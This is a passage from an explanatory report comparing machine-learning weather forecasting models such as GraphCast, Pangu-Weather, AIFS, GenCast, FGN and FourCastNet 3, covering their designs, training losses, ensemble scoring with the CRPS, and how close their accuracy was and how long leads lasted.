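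The processor then passes messages along the links between nodes. For a link with data $e$ from a sending node $v_s$ to a receiving node $v_r$, a small network computes a message, and a second one combines all the messages that arrive at a node:

$$e' = \mathrm{MLP}(e,\,v_s,\,v_r), \qquad v_r' = \mathrm{MLP}\Bigl(v_r,\ \sum e'\Bigr)$$

The processor adds both results to the old values and runs this exchange 16 times, with different parameters each time. Neighbouring nodes are about 120 km apart, so 16 rounds between neighbours would carry information only about 1,900 km. To carry it further, GraphCast's mesh also keeps the links from every earlier stage of the division, back to the original icosahedron, whose edges span about 7,000 km. Lam and colleagues call this a multi-mesh.

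The decoder maps the data back to the grid by finding the triangle that contains each grid point and combining the data from the triangle's three corners into the predicted change at that point.

### GraphCast's loss and training schedule

The loss that GraphCast's training minimised is a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\ \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\ \sum_{j} s_j\, w_j\, a_i\,\bigl(\hat{x}_{i,j}^{\,d+\tau} - x_{i,j}^{\,d+\tau}\bigr)^2$$

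The sums run over starting dates $d$, forecast steps $\tau$, grid points $i$ and variables $j$, with each pressure level counting as a separate variable. The prediction is $\hat{x}$ and ERA5's value is $x$. There are three weights:

- $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell, the same correction as in the RMSE formula.
- $s_j$ is one divided by the variance of the variable's change over six hours. Geopotential can change by hundreds of units in that time and humidity by a few thousandths, so without this weight humidity would hardly affect the training.
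- $w_j$ sets the importance of each variable. For variables above the surface it is proportional to pressure, so an error at 1,000 hPa counts 20 times as much as one at 50 hPa. Temperature two metres above the ground counts as much as temperature at all 37 levels combined.

GraphCast did worse than HRES mainly in the stratosphere, where the weights $w_j$ are lowest. Lam and colleagues think the low weights may be part of the reason, but they do not claim to fully understand the cause.

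Training updated the network's parameters 311,000 times. For the first 300,000 updates, the network predicted a single six-hour step. For the last 11,000, it predicted chains of steps, starting with two and adding one every 1,000 updates until it reached 12. These later updates made much smaller adjustments to the parameters. Training on chains uses a lot of memory because the computer has to trace the error back through every step. The team saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all.

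### AIFS, a combination of both families

ECMWF's AIFS has what Lang and colleagues call a sliding-window transformer between its graph encoder and decoder. The transformer applies attention only among neighbouring points. Pangu-Weather's approach is similar, but its windows are blocks of a regular cube.

AIFS also uses a different grid from the others. According to *MAUSAM*, its input and output are on the N320 reduced Gaussian grid, which has points about 30 km apart and fewer of them in each row towards the poles, so they don't crowd together there. The model forecasts six variables at 13 levels, the usual surface variables, and several that Pangu-Weather lacks, including rain and cloud cover.

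Its training loss is the mean squared error, as in GraphCast. Training first uses ERA5 from 1979 to 2018, then ECMWF's operational analyses. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) reports that FengWu's developers added a similar second stage, with analyses from 2017 to 2021, for the version of their model in daily use.

The table compares these designs and Keisler's. "Values per point" counts each variable at each level separately. A dash marks an uncertain figure.

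| Model | Grid | Pressure levels | Values per point | Step | Parameters | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 1° | 13 | 78 | 6 hours | about 7 million | error scaled by typical three-hour change, up to 12 steps |
| FourCastNet | 0.25° | 4 | 20 | 6 hours | – | equal standing for all variables, up to 2 steps |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.25° | 13 | 69 | 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours | 4 × 64 million | weighted absolute error, 1 step |
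| GraphCast | 0.25° | 37 | 227 | 6 hours | 36.7 million | weighted squared error, up to 12 steps |
| AIFS | N320, about 30 km | 13 | at least 89 | 6 hours | – | squared error |

### Did the choice of architecture matter?

The models differ widely in design, but that alone doesn't show that architecture hardly mattered. A fair test would be to train two designs on the same data with the same amount of computing, then score both. None of the three 2022 papers from Nvidia, Huawei and DeepMind did this with a rival's network. They compared finished systems, which differ in many ways at once.

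Bi and colleagues at Huawei found that Pangu-Weather's errors were typically about 30 per cent lower than FourCastNet's, and they credit the three-dimensional design and the longer steps in particular. However, Pangu-Weather also had more than three times as many variables and six times as many training snapshots, and its training used roughly 100 times as much computing. Any of these could explain part of the gap. Pathak and colleagues found that FourCastNet became more accurate as they added variables. Bi and colleagues also write that they didn't test their design choices exhaustively because training took so much computing.

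GraphCast is better evidence on Huawei's two ideas because it uses neither. It puts all 37 height levels at a grid point into one long list of numbers instead of giving height its own dimension, and it forecasts in six-hour steps. Huawei's team had blamed these two features for FourCastNet's errors, yet GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on nearly all measures in DeepMind's own comparison. A separate height dimension and longer steps may well have helped Pangu-Weather, but neither was necessary for an accurate model.

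Pangu-Weather had no multi-mesh and was not trained on chains of steps. It made each forecast from the weather at only one moment, while GraphCast used two. Huawei's team expected that using more moments would improve accuracy but lacked the resources to try it.

The controlled tests that exist change one part of a model and keep the rest. The most informative is a test of GraphCast's multi-mesh. Lam and colleagues trained a second version with the same encoder, decoder and nodes, but kept only the shortest links between nodes, which reduced the number of links from 327,660 to 245,760. The full model was better for every variable, except at 50 hPa beyond five days. The gain was especially large for geopotential and, in the first five days, for sea-level pressure. Without the longer links, GraphCast would not have beaten HRES on geopotential in those five days, one of the results that made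 the model famous.

The multi-mesh mattered a great deal for GraphCast. But the test shows only that an accurate model needs some way to move information over long distances, not that it needs a multi-mesh. Pangu-Weather uses shifting windows and merged tokens for this, and FourCastNet uses waves that span the globe.

Lam and colleagues compared versions of GraphCast trained on chains of different lengths. Those trained on shorter chains tended to be more accurate in the first days and less accurate later. The versions with longer chains had slightly more training in total, but the team doubts that this explains the difference. Part of the benefit of longer chains comes from smoother forecasts, which lower the average error when the details are uncertain. In early experiments, using the weather at two moments as input worked better than using one, but adding a third didn't improve the results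 enough to justify the extra memory.

How a model was trained also affected its accuracy. GraphCast's developers trained four copies of the model on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and tested all of them on 2021. The copies with more recent data were generally more accurate. Adding older data, from 1959 to 1978, made little difference. Bi and colleagues report that Pangu-Weather was still improving when training stopped, so longer training would probably have made the same design more accurate.

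These tests don't show whether a transformer would beat a graph network on equal terms. Lam and colleagues point out that transformers for large inputs usually limit which tokens can interact, which in effect makes them similar to graph networks. For example, a window of 144 tokens in Pangu-Weather works much like a small graph in which every node is linked to every other. AIFS combines a graph network with a transformer.

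The choice among broad families of architecture therefore mattered little. *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, a review of the field, describes strong results from shifted-window transformers, graph networks and a spherical version of FourCastNet's Fourier method. But the details within a family did matter, since removing a single feature could eliminate a model's advantage over the physics-based forecast.

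### Common ingredients and secrets

The strong models have a lot in common. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS all trained on about 39 or 40 years of ERA5, at or near its full resolution. They describe the upper atmosphere at 13 or more levels, whereas FourCastNet had four. They compress the grid before most of the computation and pass information well beyond neighbouring points. Each also limits the build-up of errors, either by taking fewer forecast steps or by training on several steps in a row.

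Some of these similarities came from the shared benchmark. Huawei's team took its 13 pressure levels from WeatherBench, and DeepMind's team used the same 13 to evaluate GraphCast. According to *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, FengWu has the same resolution, number of levels and training years as Pangu-Weather, and also has 69 input variables.

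The basic network designs were also public. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on a later model, says that developers typically adopted architectures from computer vision and added features suited to a spherical, three-dimensional atmosphere. This describes FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather well. GraphCast's design came from published research on simulating fluids and other physical systems.

Of the three companies' models, Nvidia's FourCastNet came closest to depending on a method the others lacked. Its Fourier layer came from a paper that shared several authors with FourCastNet, including Anima Anandkumar and Morteza Mardani, so Nvidia's team knew the method unusually well. That paper had not yet been presented at its conference when FourCastNet's preprint appeared. But Huawei and DeepMind both built more accurate models without that layer.

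Pangu-Weather's position tables and set of four step lengths, and GraphCast's multi-mesh, were new when the papers came out, so rivals could not have copied them from an earlier publication. Little remained secret after publication, because the papers give the layer sizes, learning rates, loss weights and length of training. Even while the methods were secret, neither company had a monopoly on accurate forecasts, because each had found its own way around the problem that the other's invention solved.

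## Did the developers also arrive together at probability forecasts?

The models of 2022 were built to give a single forecast. Developers next wanted a good ensemble, which shows how likely each outcome is, and Google DeepMind kept its lead longer in this work. In December 2023 it published GenCast, which beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (ENS). No other developer published a comparable result at full resolution for about a year. GenCast's rivals used a different training method, so DeepMind's lead did not depend on a technique that others needed.

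### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 40 mm of rain on town A or town B, and will leave the other town dry. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, averaged over the two towns.

| Forecast for A and B | If the storm hits A | If the storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 800 | 800 | 800 |
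| 20 mm and 20 mm | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error gives each town half the storm's rain, which cannot happen. Each town gets either 40 mm or none, with equal probability, so a forecast of $x$ mm for one town has an expected squared error of $\tfrac12(40-x)^2+\tfrac12x^2$. This is lowest at $x=20$, the average of the two outcomes.

A forecast that places a full-strength storm in the wrong town is penalized twice, for predicting rain where none fell and for missing it where it did. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) explain in *AIFS-CRPS* that training on squared error encourages a network to avoid it by smoothing its forecasts. The smoothing increases with lead time because the storm's position becomes less certain.

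Absolute error, which Huawei used to train Pangu-Weather, does not solve the problem because it favours the median outcome. If the storm were equally likely to hit any one of three towns, the median for each town would be no rain.

Averaging also distorts quantities that combine several variables. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, even though the speed will be 10 m/s either way. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found this effect in an ensemble they made with GraphCast. The ensemble underestimated wind speeds, particularly at longer lead times.

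They had made that ensemble simply by running GraphCast from many slightly different starting states. Each forecast was still blurred, and the forecasts were too similar to one another. The ensemble beat ENS on only 27 per cent of the combinations of variable, level and lead time that Price and colleagues tested. Fudan University's FuXi did better with altered starting states. Its ensemble was competitive with ENS up to about seven days, but it also had blurred forecasts and too little spread at longer lead times.

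### Scoring an ensemble

An ensemble needs a score that does not reward blurring. For $M$ forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and a true value $o$, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|f_m-o|\;-\;\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,\,n}|f_m-f_n|$$

where $m$ and $n$ each run over all the forecasts.

The first term is the average error of the forecasts. The second is half the average difference between pairs of forecasts, so an ensemble gets credit for covering several outcomes. With only one forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

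An ensemble for town A has two forecasts, one of 40 mm and one of 0 mm. If the storm hits, the average error is (0 + 40)/2 = 20. The differences between forecasts add up to 80, and 80/8 = 10, so the CRPS is 20 − 10 = 10. It is also 10 if the storm misses. Two blurred forecasts of 20 mm would score 20 in either case. Two forecasts of 40 mm would score 0 if the storm hits and 40 if it misses, which also averages 20. The ensemble that contains both possibilities has the lowest expected score, which is the best of the three.

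One weakness of the CRPS is that it scores each place separately. Suppose one forecast floods both towns and the other leaves both dry. Each town still has one forecast of 40 mm and one of 0 mm, so the CRPS is still 10, although neither forecast is possible. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) points out that shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at each grid point would ruin the maps without changing the score.

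Researchers therefore also check other properties, such as the spread/skill ratio, which compares how much the forecasts differ from one another with the RMSE of their average. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. Google Research notes that a ratio near 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an ensemble to be reliable.

### NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and learning

Google researchers published NeuralGCM in November 2023, a month before GenCast. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air motion but represents smaller processes with a neural network instead of the usual approximate formulas. The whole system, including the equation solver, can be trained as one.

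NeuralGCM's 50-member ensemble was competitive with ENS in accuracy. However, its grid was 1.4 degrees, or about 155 km at the equator, far coarser than a weather service would use. A finer grid would take much more computation because the equation solver limits the length of each time step. Bonev and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's forecasts still lost a significant amount of fine detail, even though its training used the CRPS.

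NeuralGCM shows that ECMWF and DeepMind both had early contact with CRPS training. Its authors included Peter Dueben of ECMWF and three DeepMind researchers who also worked on GenCast, Peter Battaglia, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and Matthew Willson. Both organisations later built ensembles trained on this score.

### GenCast's diffusion method

GenCast uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. It forecasts 12 hours at a time, starting each step with random noise across the globe. A network removes the noise in stages, guided by the weather at the two previous time steps, to produce the predicted change over the next 12 hours. Repeating the process with different starting noise produces an ensemble of different forecasts.

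To train the network, DeepMind's team took real changes in the weather from ERA5, added noise, and had the network recover the originals. Leaving out the weights for area and variable, the training minimised

$$\lambda(\sigma)\,\bigl(D_\theta(Z+\varepsilon;\;X_t,\,X_{t-12\text{h}},\,\sigma)-Z\bigr)^2$$

Here $Z$ is the real change, $\varepsilon$ is noise of strength $\sigma$, $D_\theta$ is the network, and $\lambda(\sigma)$ weights each noise level.

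This is still a squared error, but the final forecast is not blurred. When noise hides almost everything, the network's best estimate in the earlier example is half a storm in each town. But each stage removes only part of the noise, and the result makes one town look slightly more likely than the other. Later estimates put more of the storm in that town, until all of it is there.

This method is slower. In the December 2023 version, each 12-hour step took 39 runs of the network, so a 15-day forecast took 1,170. The network resembles GraphCast's but has a transformer in the middle. DeepMind trained it only on single steps, without the later training on chains of steps that GraphCast received.

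Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) tested how much diffusion mattered to GenCast in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*. They trained a model with the same architecture to make one forecast per starting state, then ran it from many altered states. Its CRPS was better than or competitive with that of ENS on 82 per cent of targets, so GenCast's design was strong even without diffusion. But this version was consistently overconfident, and GenCast beat it on 99 per cent of targets.

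### On what share of targets did GenCast beat ENS?

DeepMind compared GenCast with ENS on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and has published several figures for the result.

| Where the figure appears | GenCast's grid | Share of all targets | Share beyond 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint, December 2023 | 1° | 97.3% | 100% |
| Revised preprint | 0.25° | 97.4% | 99.8% |
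| *Nature*, December 2024 | 0.25° | 97.2% | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's announcement, December 2024 | 0.25° | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Google's research page | – | "over 96%" | – |

The *Nature* figure of 97.2 per cent, or about 1,283 targets, is the one to use because it comes from the peer-reviewed version and counts only statistically significant wins. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the same overall share in its announcement, but its figure for forecasts beyond 36 hours matches the revised preprint.

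Google cites the *Nature* paper beside its figure of "over 96%", but the wording is closer to the abstract of the first preprint. That abstract gave a single figure, more than 96 per cent, for both the CRPS and the ensemble-mean RMSE. The preprint's separate results were 97.3 per cent for the CRPS and 96.4 per cent for the RMSE. The figures are consistent, and the difference doesn't affect the comparison with other developers.

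The share of targets on which GenCast beat ENS also doesn't measure the size of each win. In the first preprint, GenCast's CRPS was better than that of ENS by an average of 4.8 per cent for variables above the surface and 7.9 per cent for surface variables. The 1,320 targets are also not independent. A model that forecasts temperature well at one height will probably do so at the next, so one strength can produce many wins.

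The test also used weather from 2019, when ENS had a grid of about 0.2 degrees. ECMWF refined the grid to about 0.1 degrees in June 2023, before GenCast was published. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) later compared GenCast with ENS on weather from 2023, judging both against ECMWF's operational analysis, and found that GenCast still had an advantage.

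### AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's ensemble

ECMWF also tried diffusion first, and by October 2024 it had described a diffusion version of AIFS whose scores were competitive with those of ENS. It published AIFS-CRPS on 23 December 2024, 19 days after GenCast appeared in *Nature*. AIFS ENS, the machine-learning ensemble that ECMWF later put into daily service, uses the AIFS-CRPS method.

AIFS-CRPS has much the same structure as AIFS, but its network also receives random numbers at every point of its internal mesh. These numbers adjust the layers that rescale data inside the network, so each set produces a slightly different forecast. Training generates a small ensemble of forecasts from the same starting state, calculates the ensemble's CRPS against ERA5, and adjusts the network to lower that score. Each six-hour step takes one run of the network, while GenCast needs 39 runs for a 12-hour step.

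The full-resolution version trained with only two forecasts at a time, to save computing. The ordinary CRPS penalises small ensembles, so statisticians use a "fair" version that replaces $2M^2$ in the formula with $2M(M-1)$. But with two forecasts, the fair version gives a perfect score of zero whenever one is exactly right, however wrong the other is. If the storm drops 40 mm on town A and the forecasts are 40 mm and 0 mm, the fair CRPS is 20 − 80/4 = 0. It would still be zero if the wrong forecast were 400 mm, because the extra error and the extra spread cancel out.

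Lang and colleagues therefore used an "almost fair" score:

$$\text{afCRPS} = 0.95\times\text{fair CRPS} + 0.05\times\text{CRPS}$$

With this score, the wrong forecast of 0 mm gets a penalty of 0.5 and the wrong forecast of 400 mm gets a penalty of 4.5, so training discourages absurd values.

Early versions also accumulated small false details as the forecast advanced step by step. AIFS normally adds a predicted change to the current weather. To move a storm, the network has to cancel it exactly at its old position, and anything left over carries into the next step. The team largely fixed this by adding the change to a coarse copy of the current weather, with points about 310 km apart, so the network has to produce new fine detail at each step.

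ECMWF tested AIFS-CRPS from February to September 2024 against ENS, its physics-based ensemble, which has a finer resolution. For variables such as wind and pressure well above the ground, AIFS-CRPS typically scored 5 to 20 per cent better. The full-resolution version was also better for most surface variables, but its rain forecasts were better only for about the first eight days. At 100 hPa and above, it often scored worse than ENS. Its forecasts also spread too widely for some variables, including Z500, probably because they started from states that ECMWF had altered to suit ENS.

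### FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2

In June 2025, DeepMind published FGN (functional generative network), which replaced diffusion with CRPS training. Google uses it in WeatherNext 2, a successor to its service based on GenCast.

For FGN, Alet and colleagues reused most of GenCast's network design but made the network larger. At each step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and uses the same 32 everywhere on the globe, whereas AIFS-CRPS uses separate ones for each of the 40,320 points on its mesh. FGN's random numbers change how the whole network behaves, so each draw in effect creates a slightly different model. To account for uncertainty about the model itself, DeepMind also trained four copies of the network from different random starting parameters, and each copy produces a quarter of the ensemble.

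All the variation in an output of about 87 million values has to come from the 32 numbers. Alet and colleagues speculate that this is why FGN produces coherent maps even though its training scored each place separately. With so few sources of variation, the easiest way for the network to get every place right may be to learn how the places depend on one another. They add that the limit may also cause the faint honeycomb patterns in some of FGN's humidity forecasts.

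FGN's CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9 per cent of targets in 2023, by an average of 6.5 per cent and at most 18 per cent. FGN also scored better on at least 99 per cent of targets when the score covered whole regions instead of single points. A smaller version, with one network instead of four and no training on multi-step forecasts, still scored better than GenCast on almost every target, so the extra size cannot explain the whole gain.

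Google says WeatherNext 2 improves on its GenCast service by "around 10-20%", but does not say which score it means. The paper's average improvement of 6.5 per cent is the safer figure. FGN is also about eight times as fast as GenCast because it runs the network only once per step.

### FourCastNet 3

Nvidia published FourCastNet 3 in July 2025 with partners at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Caltech. Unlike the first FourCastNet, it works on a sphere. Most of its layers combine data from nearby points, and about one in five uses waves that span the globe.

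FourCastNet 3 gets its randomness from maps of noise that change gradually over time, some with broad patterns and some with fine ones. Training used ensembles of 16 forecasts and two kinds of CRPS. One compares the forecasts with ERA5 at each point, and the other compares the strength of waves of every length, which penalises both blurring and false detail. The model also predicts the next state of the weather directly instead of adding a change to the current one, because the team found that this reduced the build-up of small errors.

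In Nvidia's tests on data from 2020, the model beat ENS and kept a realistic level of detail for up to 60 days. A 15-day forecast takes one minute on one graphics processor. Bonev and colleagues say in one place that its accuracy nearly matches GenCast's and in another that the two are "virtually indistinguishable". Nvidia's statement that its model only matched GenCast is fairly credible, because developers usually have an interest in showing that their own model is ahead.

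### How long did rivals take to match GenCast?

| Model | Developer | First preprint | Source of variation | Training loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Google | November 2023 | – | based on CRPS | competitive with ENS, on a coarse grid |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | noise removed in stages | squared error after removing noise | better than ENS on about 97% of targets |
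| AIFS-CRPS | ECMWF | December 2024 | random numbers at each mesh point | almost fair CRPS | better than ENS on most variables |
| FGN | Google DeepMind | June 2025 | 32 shared random numbers, four networks | fair CRPS | better than GenCast on 99.9% of targets |
| FourCastNet 3 | Nvidia and partners | July 2025 | changing maps of noise | CRPS at points and for waves | better than ENS, about level with GenCast |

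Nvidia's comparison is the best direct evidence, and it suggests a gap of 19 months, from December 2023 to July 2025. But Nvidia matched the 0.25-degree GenCast, which DeepMind described in a revised preprint during 2024. Counting from the *Nature* paper of December 2024 would give only seven months, although that start is too late because rivals could already read the preprint.

ECMWF may have matched GenCast sooner. AIFS-CRPS came out 12 months after GenCast's first preprint and improved on ENS by a similar amount, even though it was compared with a finer version of ENS. However, Lang and colleagues didn't compare AIFS-CRPS with GenCast directly, and they used a different year and different reference data, so the percentages in the two papers don't show which model was better.

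The public benchmark doesn't answer the question either. Google Research's *Headline scorecards (2020)* include CRPS results relative to ENS, but its list of participating models includes neither AIFS-CRPS nor FourCastNet 3. Another 2024 ensemble, such as FuXi-ENS, could also have matched GenCast without a direct comparison to show it.

The most likely answer is therefore 12 to 19 months. The lower figure depends on AIFS-CRPS having been about as good as GenCast, and the upper one depends on Nvidia's own test. The time could be somewhat shorter if an earlier model was as good, or longer if "nearly" matching does not count.

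Even a 12-month gap made the second round much less tightly clustered than the first. In 2022, GraphCast came out 51 days after Pangu-Weather, and within four months FengWu was ahead of GraphCast at longer lead times. DeepMind had also released a newer model, FGN, a month before Nvidia matched GenCast. Still, the delay was months rather than many years, and ECMWF and Nvidia both beat ENS without GenCast's diffusion method.

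## How close were the models in accuracy?

Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Fudan University's FuXi were close in accuracy. In forecasts of Z500 five days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was about 7 per cent smaller than Pangu-Weather's and about 10 per cent smaller than that of HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. Six months later, FuXi's error was within 2 per cent of GraphCast's. Nvidia's FourCastNet, the earliest of the four, was much less accurate than the others.

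### Scores on the weather of 2020

*Learning to Advect* (2026), which introduces the PARADIS model, gives scores for most of the leading deterministic models on the same test year. The table shows their RMSE for Z500, in units of geopotential (m²/s²). The first row is for a "forecast" that gives the average weather for the time of year.

| Model | First published | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days | 5-day error compared with HRES |
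|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal average | – | 822 | 823 | 823 | – |
| HRES | – | 139 | 308 | 805 | – |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | 136 | 296 | 781 | 4% lower |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | 126 | 276 | 734 | 10% lower |
| FuXi | June 2023 | 128 | 280 | 634 | 9% lower |
| Baguan | 2025 | 129 | 275 | 628 | 11% lower |
| PARADIS | January 2026 | 119 | 272 | 748 | 12% lower |

Dividing these figures by 9.8 converts them to metres. In five-day forecasts, the typical error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was 31 metres for HRES, 30 for Pangu-Weather and 28 for GraphCast.

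The ranking changes with lead time. GraphCast was slightly ahead of FuXi at three and five days, but FuXi's error was 14 per cent smaller at ten days. Fudan's team found a similar pattern in its own tests: the two models were equally accurate up to seven days, and FuXi was better after that. PARADIS has the lowest error in the table at three and five days but is behind three other models at ten.

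This comparison omits Ryan Keisler's model of February 2022. *SAFE* (2025) includes it in a test of how unevenly models' errors fall across types of land cover. In five-day forecasts, the largest difference in Z500 error between two types was 201 for GraphCast, 203 for FuXi, 215 for Pangu-Weather and 237 for Keisler's model. The first three are in the same order in the table above, so Keisler's overall error was probably larger than Pangu-Weather's too. Rasp and colleagues describe his model's skill as comparable to that of some operational physics-based models.

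FourCastNet was less accurate. In Huawei's test on weather from 2018, the five-day Z500 error was 462.5 for FourCastNet, 333.7 for ECMWF's forecast and 296.7 for Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error was 36 per cent lower than FourCastNet's, and the two machine-learning models were published about eight months apart.

### The models that have overtaken them

None of the models from 2022 and 2023 is still the most accurate. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), which introduces a model called Mosaic, compares several of them with later models on weather from 2022. For ensembles, this table gives the Z500 error of the average of all the forecasts.

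| Model | 1 day | 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 41.2 | 809 |
| ENS (average) | 40.9 | 622 |
| Pangu-Weather | 45.0 | 800 |
| GraphCast | 38.3 | 748 |
| Aurora | 38.1 | 668 |
| GenCast (average) | 39.2 | 608 |
| FGN (average) | 32.3 | 583 |
| Mosaic (average) | 36.8 | 610 |

FGN, DeepMind's ensemble model of June 2025, is the most accurate at both lead times. Its one-day error is 16 per cent smaller than GraphCast's, and most of that must be real progress, because averaging an ensemble hardly reduces the error at one day. At that lead time, the average of ECMWF's ensemble was less than 1 per cent better than HRES.

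Averaging alone lowered ECMWF's ten-day error by 23 per cent, so it probably explains much of GenCast and FGN's advantage over GraphCast. *Learning to Advect* reports a ten-day error of 816 for a single FGN forecast on the same year's weather, about the same as HRES.

### Many wins by a small margin

DeepMind's headline results make GraphCast's advantage sound larger than it was. Lam and colleagues compared it with HRES on 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time, and found GraphCast more accurate on about 90 per cent of them. Excluding the two highest levels, at 50 and 100 hPa, raised the share to 99.7 per cent. GraphCast was also more accurate than Pangu-Weather on 99.2 per cent of the 252 targets for which Huawei had published results.

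A share of wins depends on how consistent the advantage is as well as how large it is. Suppose the advantage averages $m$ per cent and varies from target to target with a standard deviation of $s$, following a bell curve. The share of targets won is then

$$\text{share won} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average advantage of 7 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 wins 99 per cent of targets. So does an average advantage of 0.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3.

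Weather scores vary little in this sense. Each one averages hundreds of forecasts over the whole globe, and both models forecast the same weather, so a week that is hard to predict worsens both scores. The targets also overlap, as they did for GenCast.

GraphCast also beat Pangu-Weather in *Learning to Advect*, which compares their 2020 scores on five variables at four lead times. It led on all 20 combinations, by 5 to 18 per cent, with a median margin of about 9 per cent.

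### The gap in hours

A gap in score is easier to judge as lead time. GraphCast's five-day error was 276, and Pangu-Weather reached that level of error somewhat earlier than day five. Pangu-Weather's error rose from 136 at 72 hours to 296 at 120 hours, or about 3.3 units an hour. The difference between the models at 120 hours was 20 units, so GraphCast's advantage was

$$\frac{296-276}{(296-136)/48} = \frac{20}{3.33} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

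A five-day forecast from GraphCast was about as accurate as a Pangu-Weather forecast for four days and 18 hours ahead, a difference of six hours. This assumes that error grows by the same amount each hour. If it grows by the same percentage each hour instead, the difference is a little over four hours. By the same calculation, GraphCast was seven to nine hours ahead of HRES.

Six hours is useful to a forecaster but not long compared with the other delays in the system. ECMWF needs 5.75 to 7 hours after a forecast's nominal start to collect the last observations, produce the analysis and run HRES.

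Some gaps in accuracy were wider. *Advancing Parsimonious Deep Learning Weather Prediction using the HEALPix Mesh* (2023) describes a deliberately small model with few variables and a coarse grid. At one week, the accuracy of its Z500 forecasts lagged that of GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based model by about one day of lead time.

Fudan's team measured lead time differently, using the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. On this measure, HRES gave useful Z500 forecasts for up to 9.25 days and FuXi for up to 10.5 days. Some of that gain may come from smoother forecasts, which Rasp and colleagues warn can raise this score as well as lower the RMSE.

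### Rasp's error bar

All of these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in comparing scores from different papers. Stephan Rasp, who led the work on WeatherBench 2, tells readers of his two charts, *Progress of AI-weather models over time*, to add a mental error bar of plus or minus 10 per cent.

Many models are not on WeatherBench 2, so he estimates their scores from papers that differ in test year, method and starting data, using each paper's HRES results as a reference.

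The two recent papers both tested Aurora and GraphCast on Z500 in 2022, but they disagree about which had the smaller one-day error. In *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, Aurora's error was slightly smaller than GraphCast's (38.1 against 38.3). In *Learning to Advect*, it was almost 10 per cent larger (44.4 against 40.5). The one-day figures for HRES differ even more between the papers (41.2 and 48.2), probably because HRES was scored against its own analysis in one and against ERA5 in the other. That choice matters most in the first days, and by day ten the papers' figures for HRES differ by less than 1 per cent.

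With Rasp's error bar, GraphCast's three-day error for 2020 could be from 113 to 139, Pangu-Weather's from 122 to 150, and HRES's from 125 to 153. These ranges overlap too much for anyone to rank the three systems from scores collected this way.

The error bar is too wide for comparing models that one team has scored with the same code on the same dates, because most of the uncertainty affects those models equally. GraphCast's advantage over Pangu-Weather is therefore secure. But Rasp's warning applies to models such as FengWu, whose developers mostly reported scores from their own tests.

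### The gap in months

How long GraphCast's advantage lasted depends on how close in accuracy a rival had to come. The examples below use five-day Z500 forecasts and measure time from GraphCast's preprint of December 2022.

- If an error within 2 per cent counts as a match, FuXi matched GraphCast in June 2023, after six months. Its error was 280 and GraphCast's was 276.
- If the rival's error had to be lower, the first clear case from another company is Microsoft's Aurora in May 2024, after 17 months. In *Learning to Advect*, its error on weather from 2022 was 266 and GraphCast's was 272.
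- If anything within Rasp's 10 per cent counts as a tie, GraphCast never had an advantage to lose, because Pangu-Weather was already within that range when GraphCast came out.

Google matched GraphCast's accuracy before Microsoft did. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that the more detailed version of NeuralGCM was about as accurate as GraphCast at short lead times and better on geopotential. It appeared 11 months after GraphCast, but DeepMind researchers had also worked on NeuralGCM, so it was not really a competitor's model.

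The answers vary so much because progress on this score slowed. In 2022, Pangu-Weather's five-day error was more than a third lower than FourCastNet's, and within two months GraphCast's was 7 per cent lower than Pangu-Weather's. Over the next three years, the best deterministic score in the 2020 table fell only from 276 to 272. At that pace, a rival can take a year to close the last 2 per cent of difference.

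Six months seems the most sensible figure for practical purposes. A 2 per cent difference in Z500 amounts to an hour or two of lead time, which few users would notice.

### How smoothing affects the scores

The test itself could make models look closer or further apart than they are. Smoothing is the easiest effect to calculate. Suppose the actual departures from the seasonal average have a typical size of 1. The forecast departures have size $a$, and their correlation with the actual ones is $r$. The mean squared error is then

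$$\text{MSE} = 1 + a^2 - 2ar$$

A realistic forecast departs from the seasonal average as much as the real atmosphere does, so $a=1$. But the error is lowest when $a=r$, so a developer can improve the score by shrinking the forecast towards that average.

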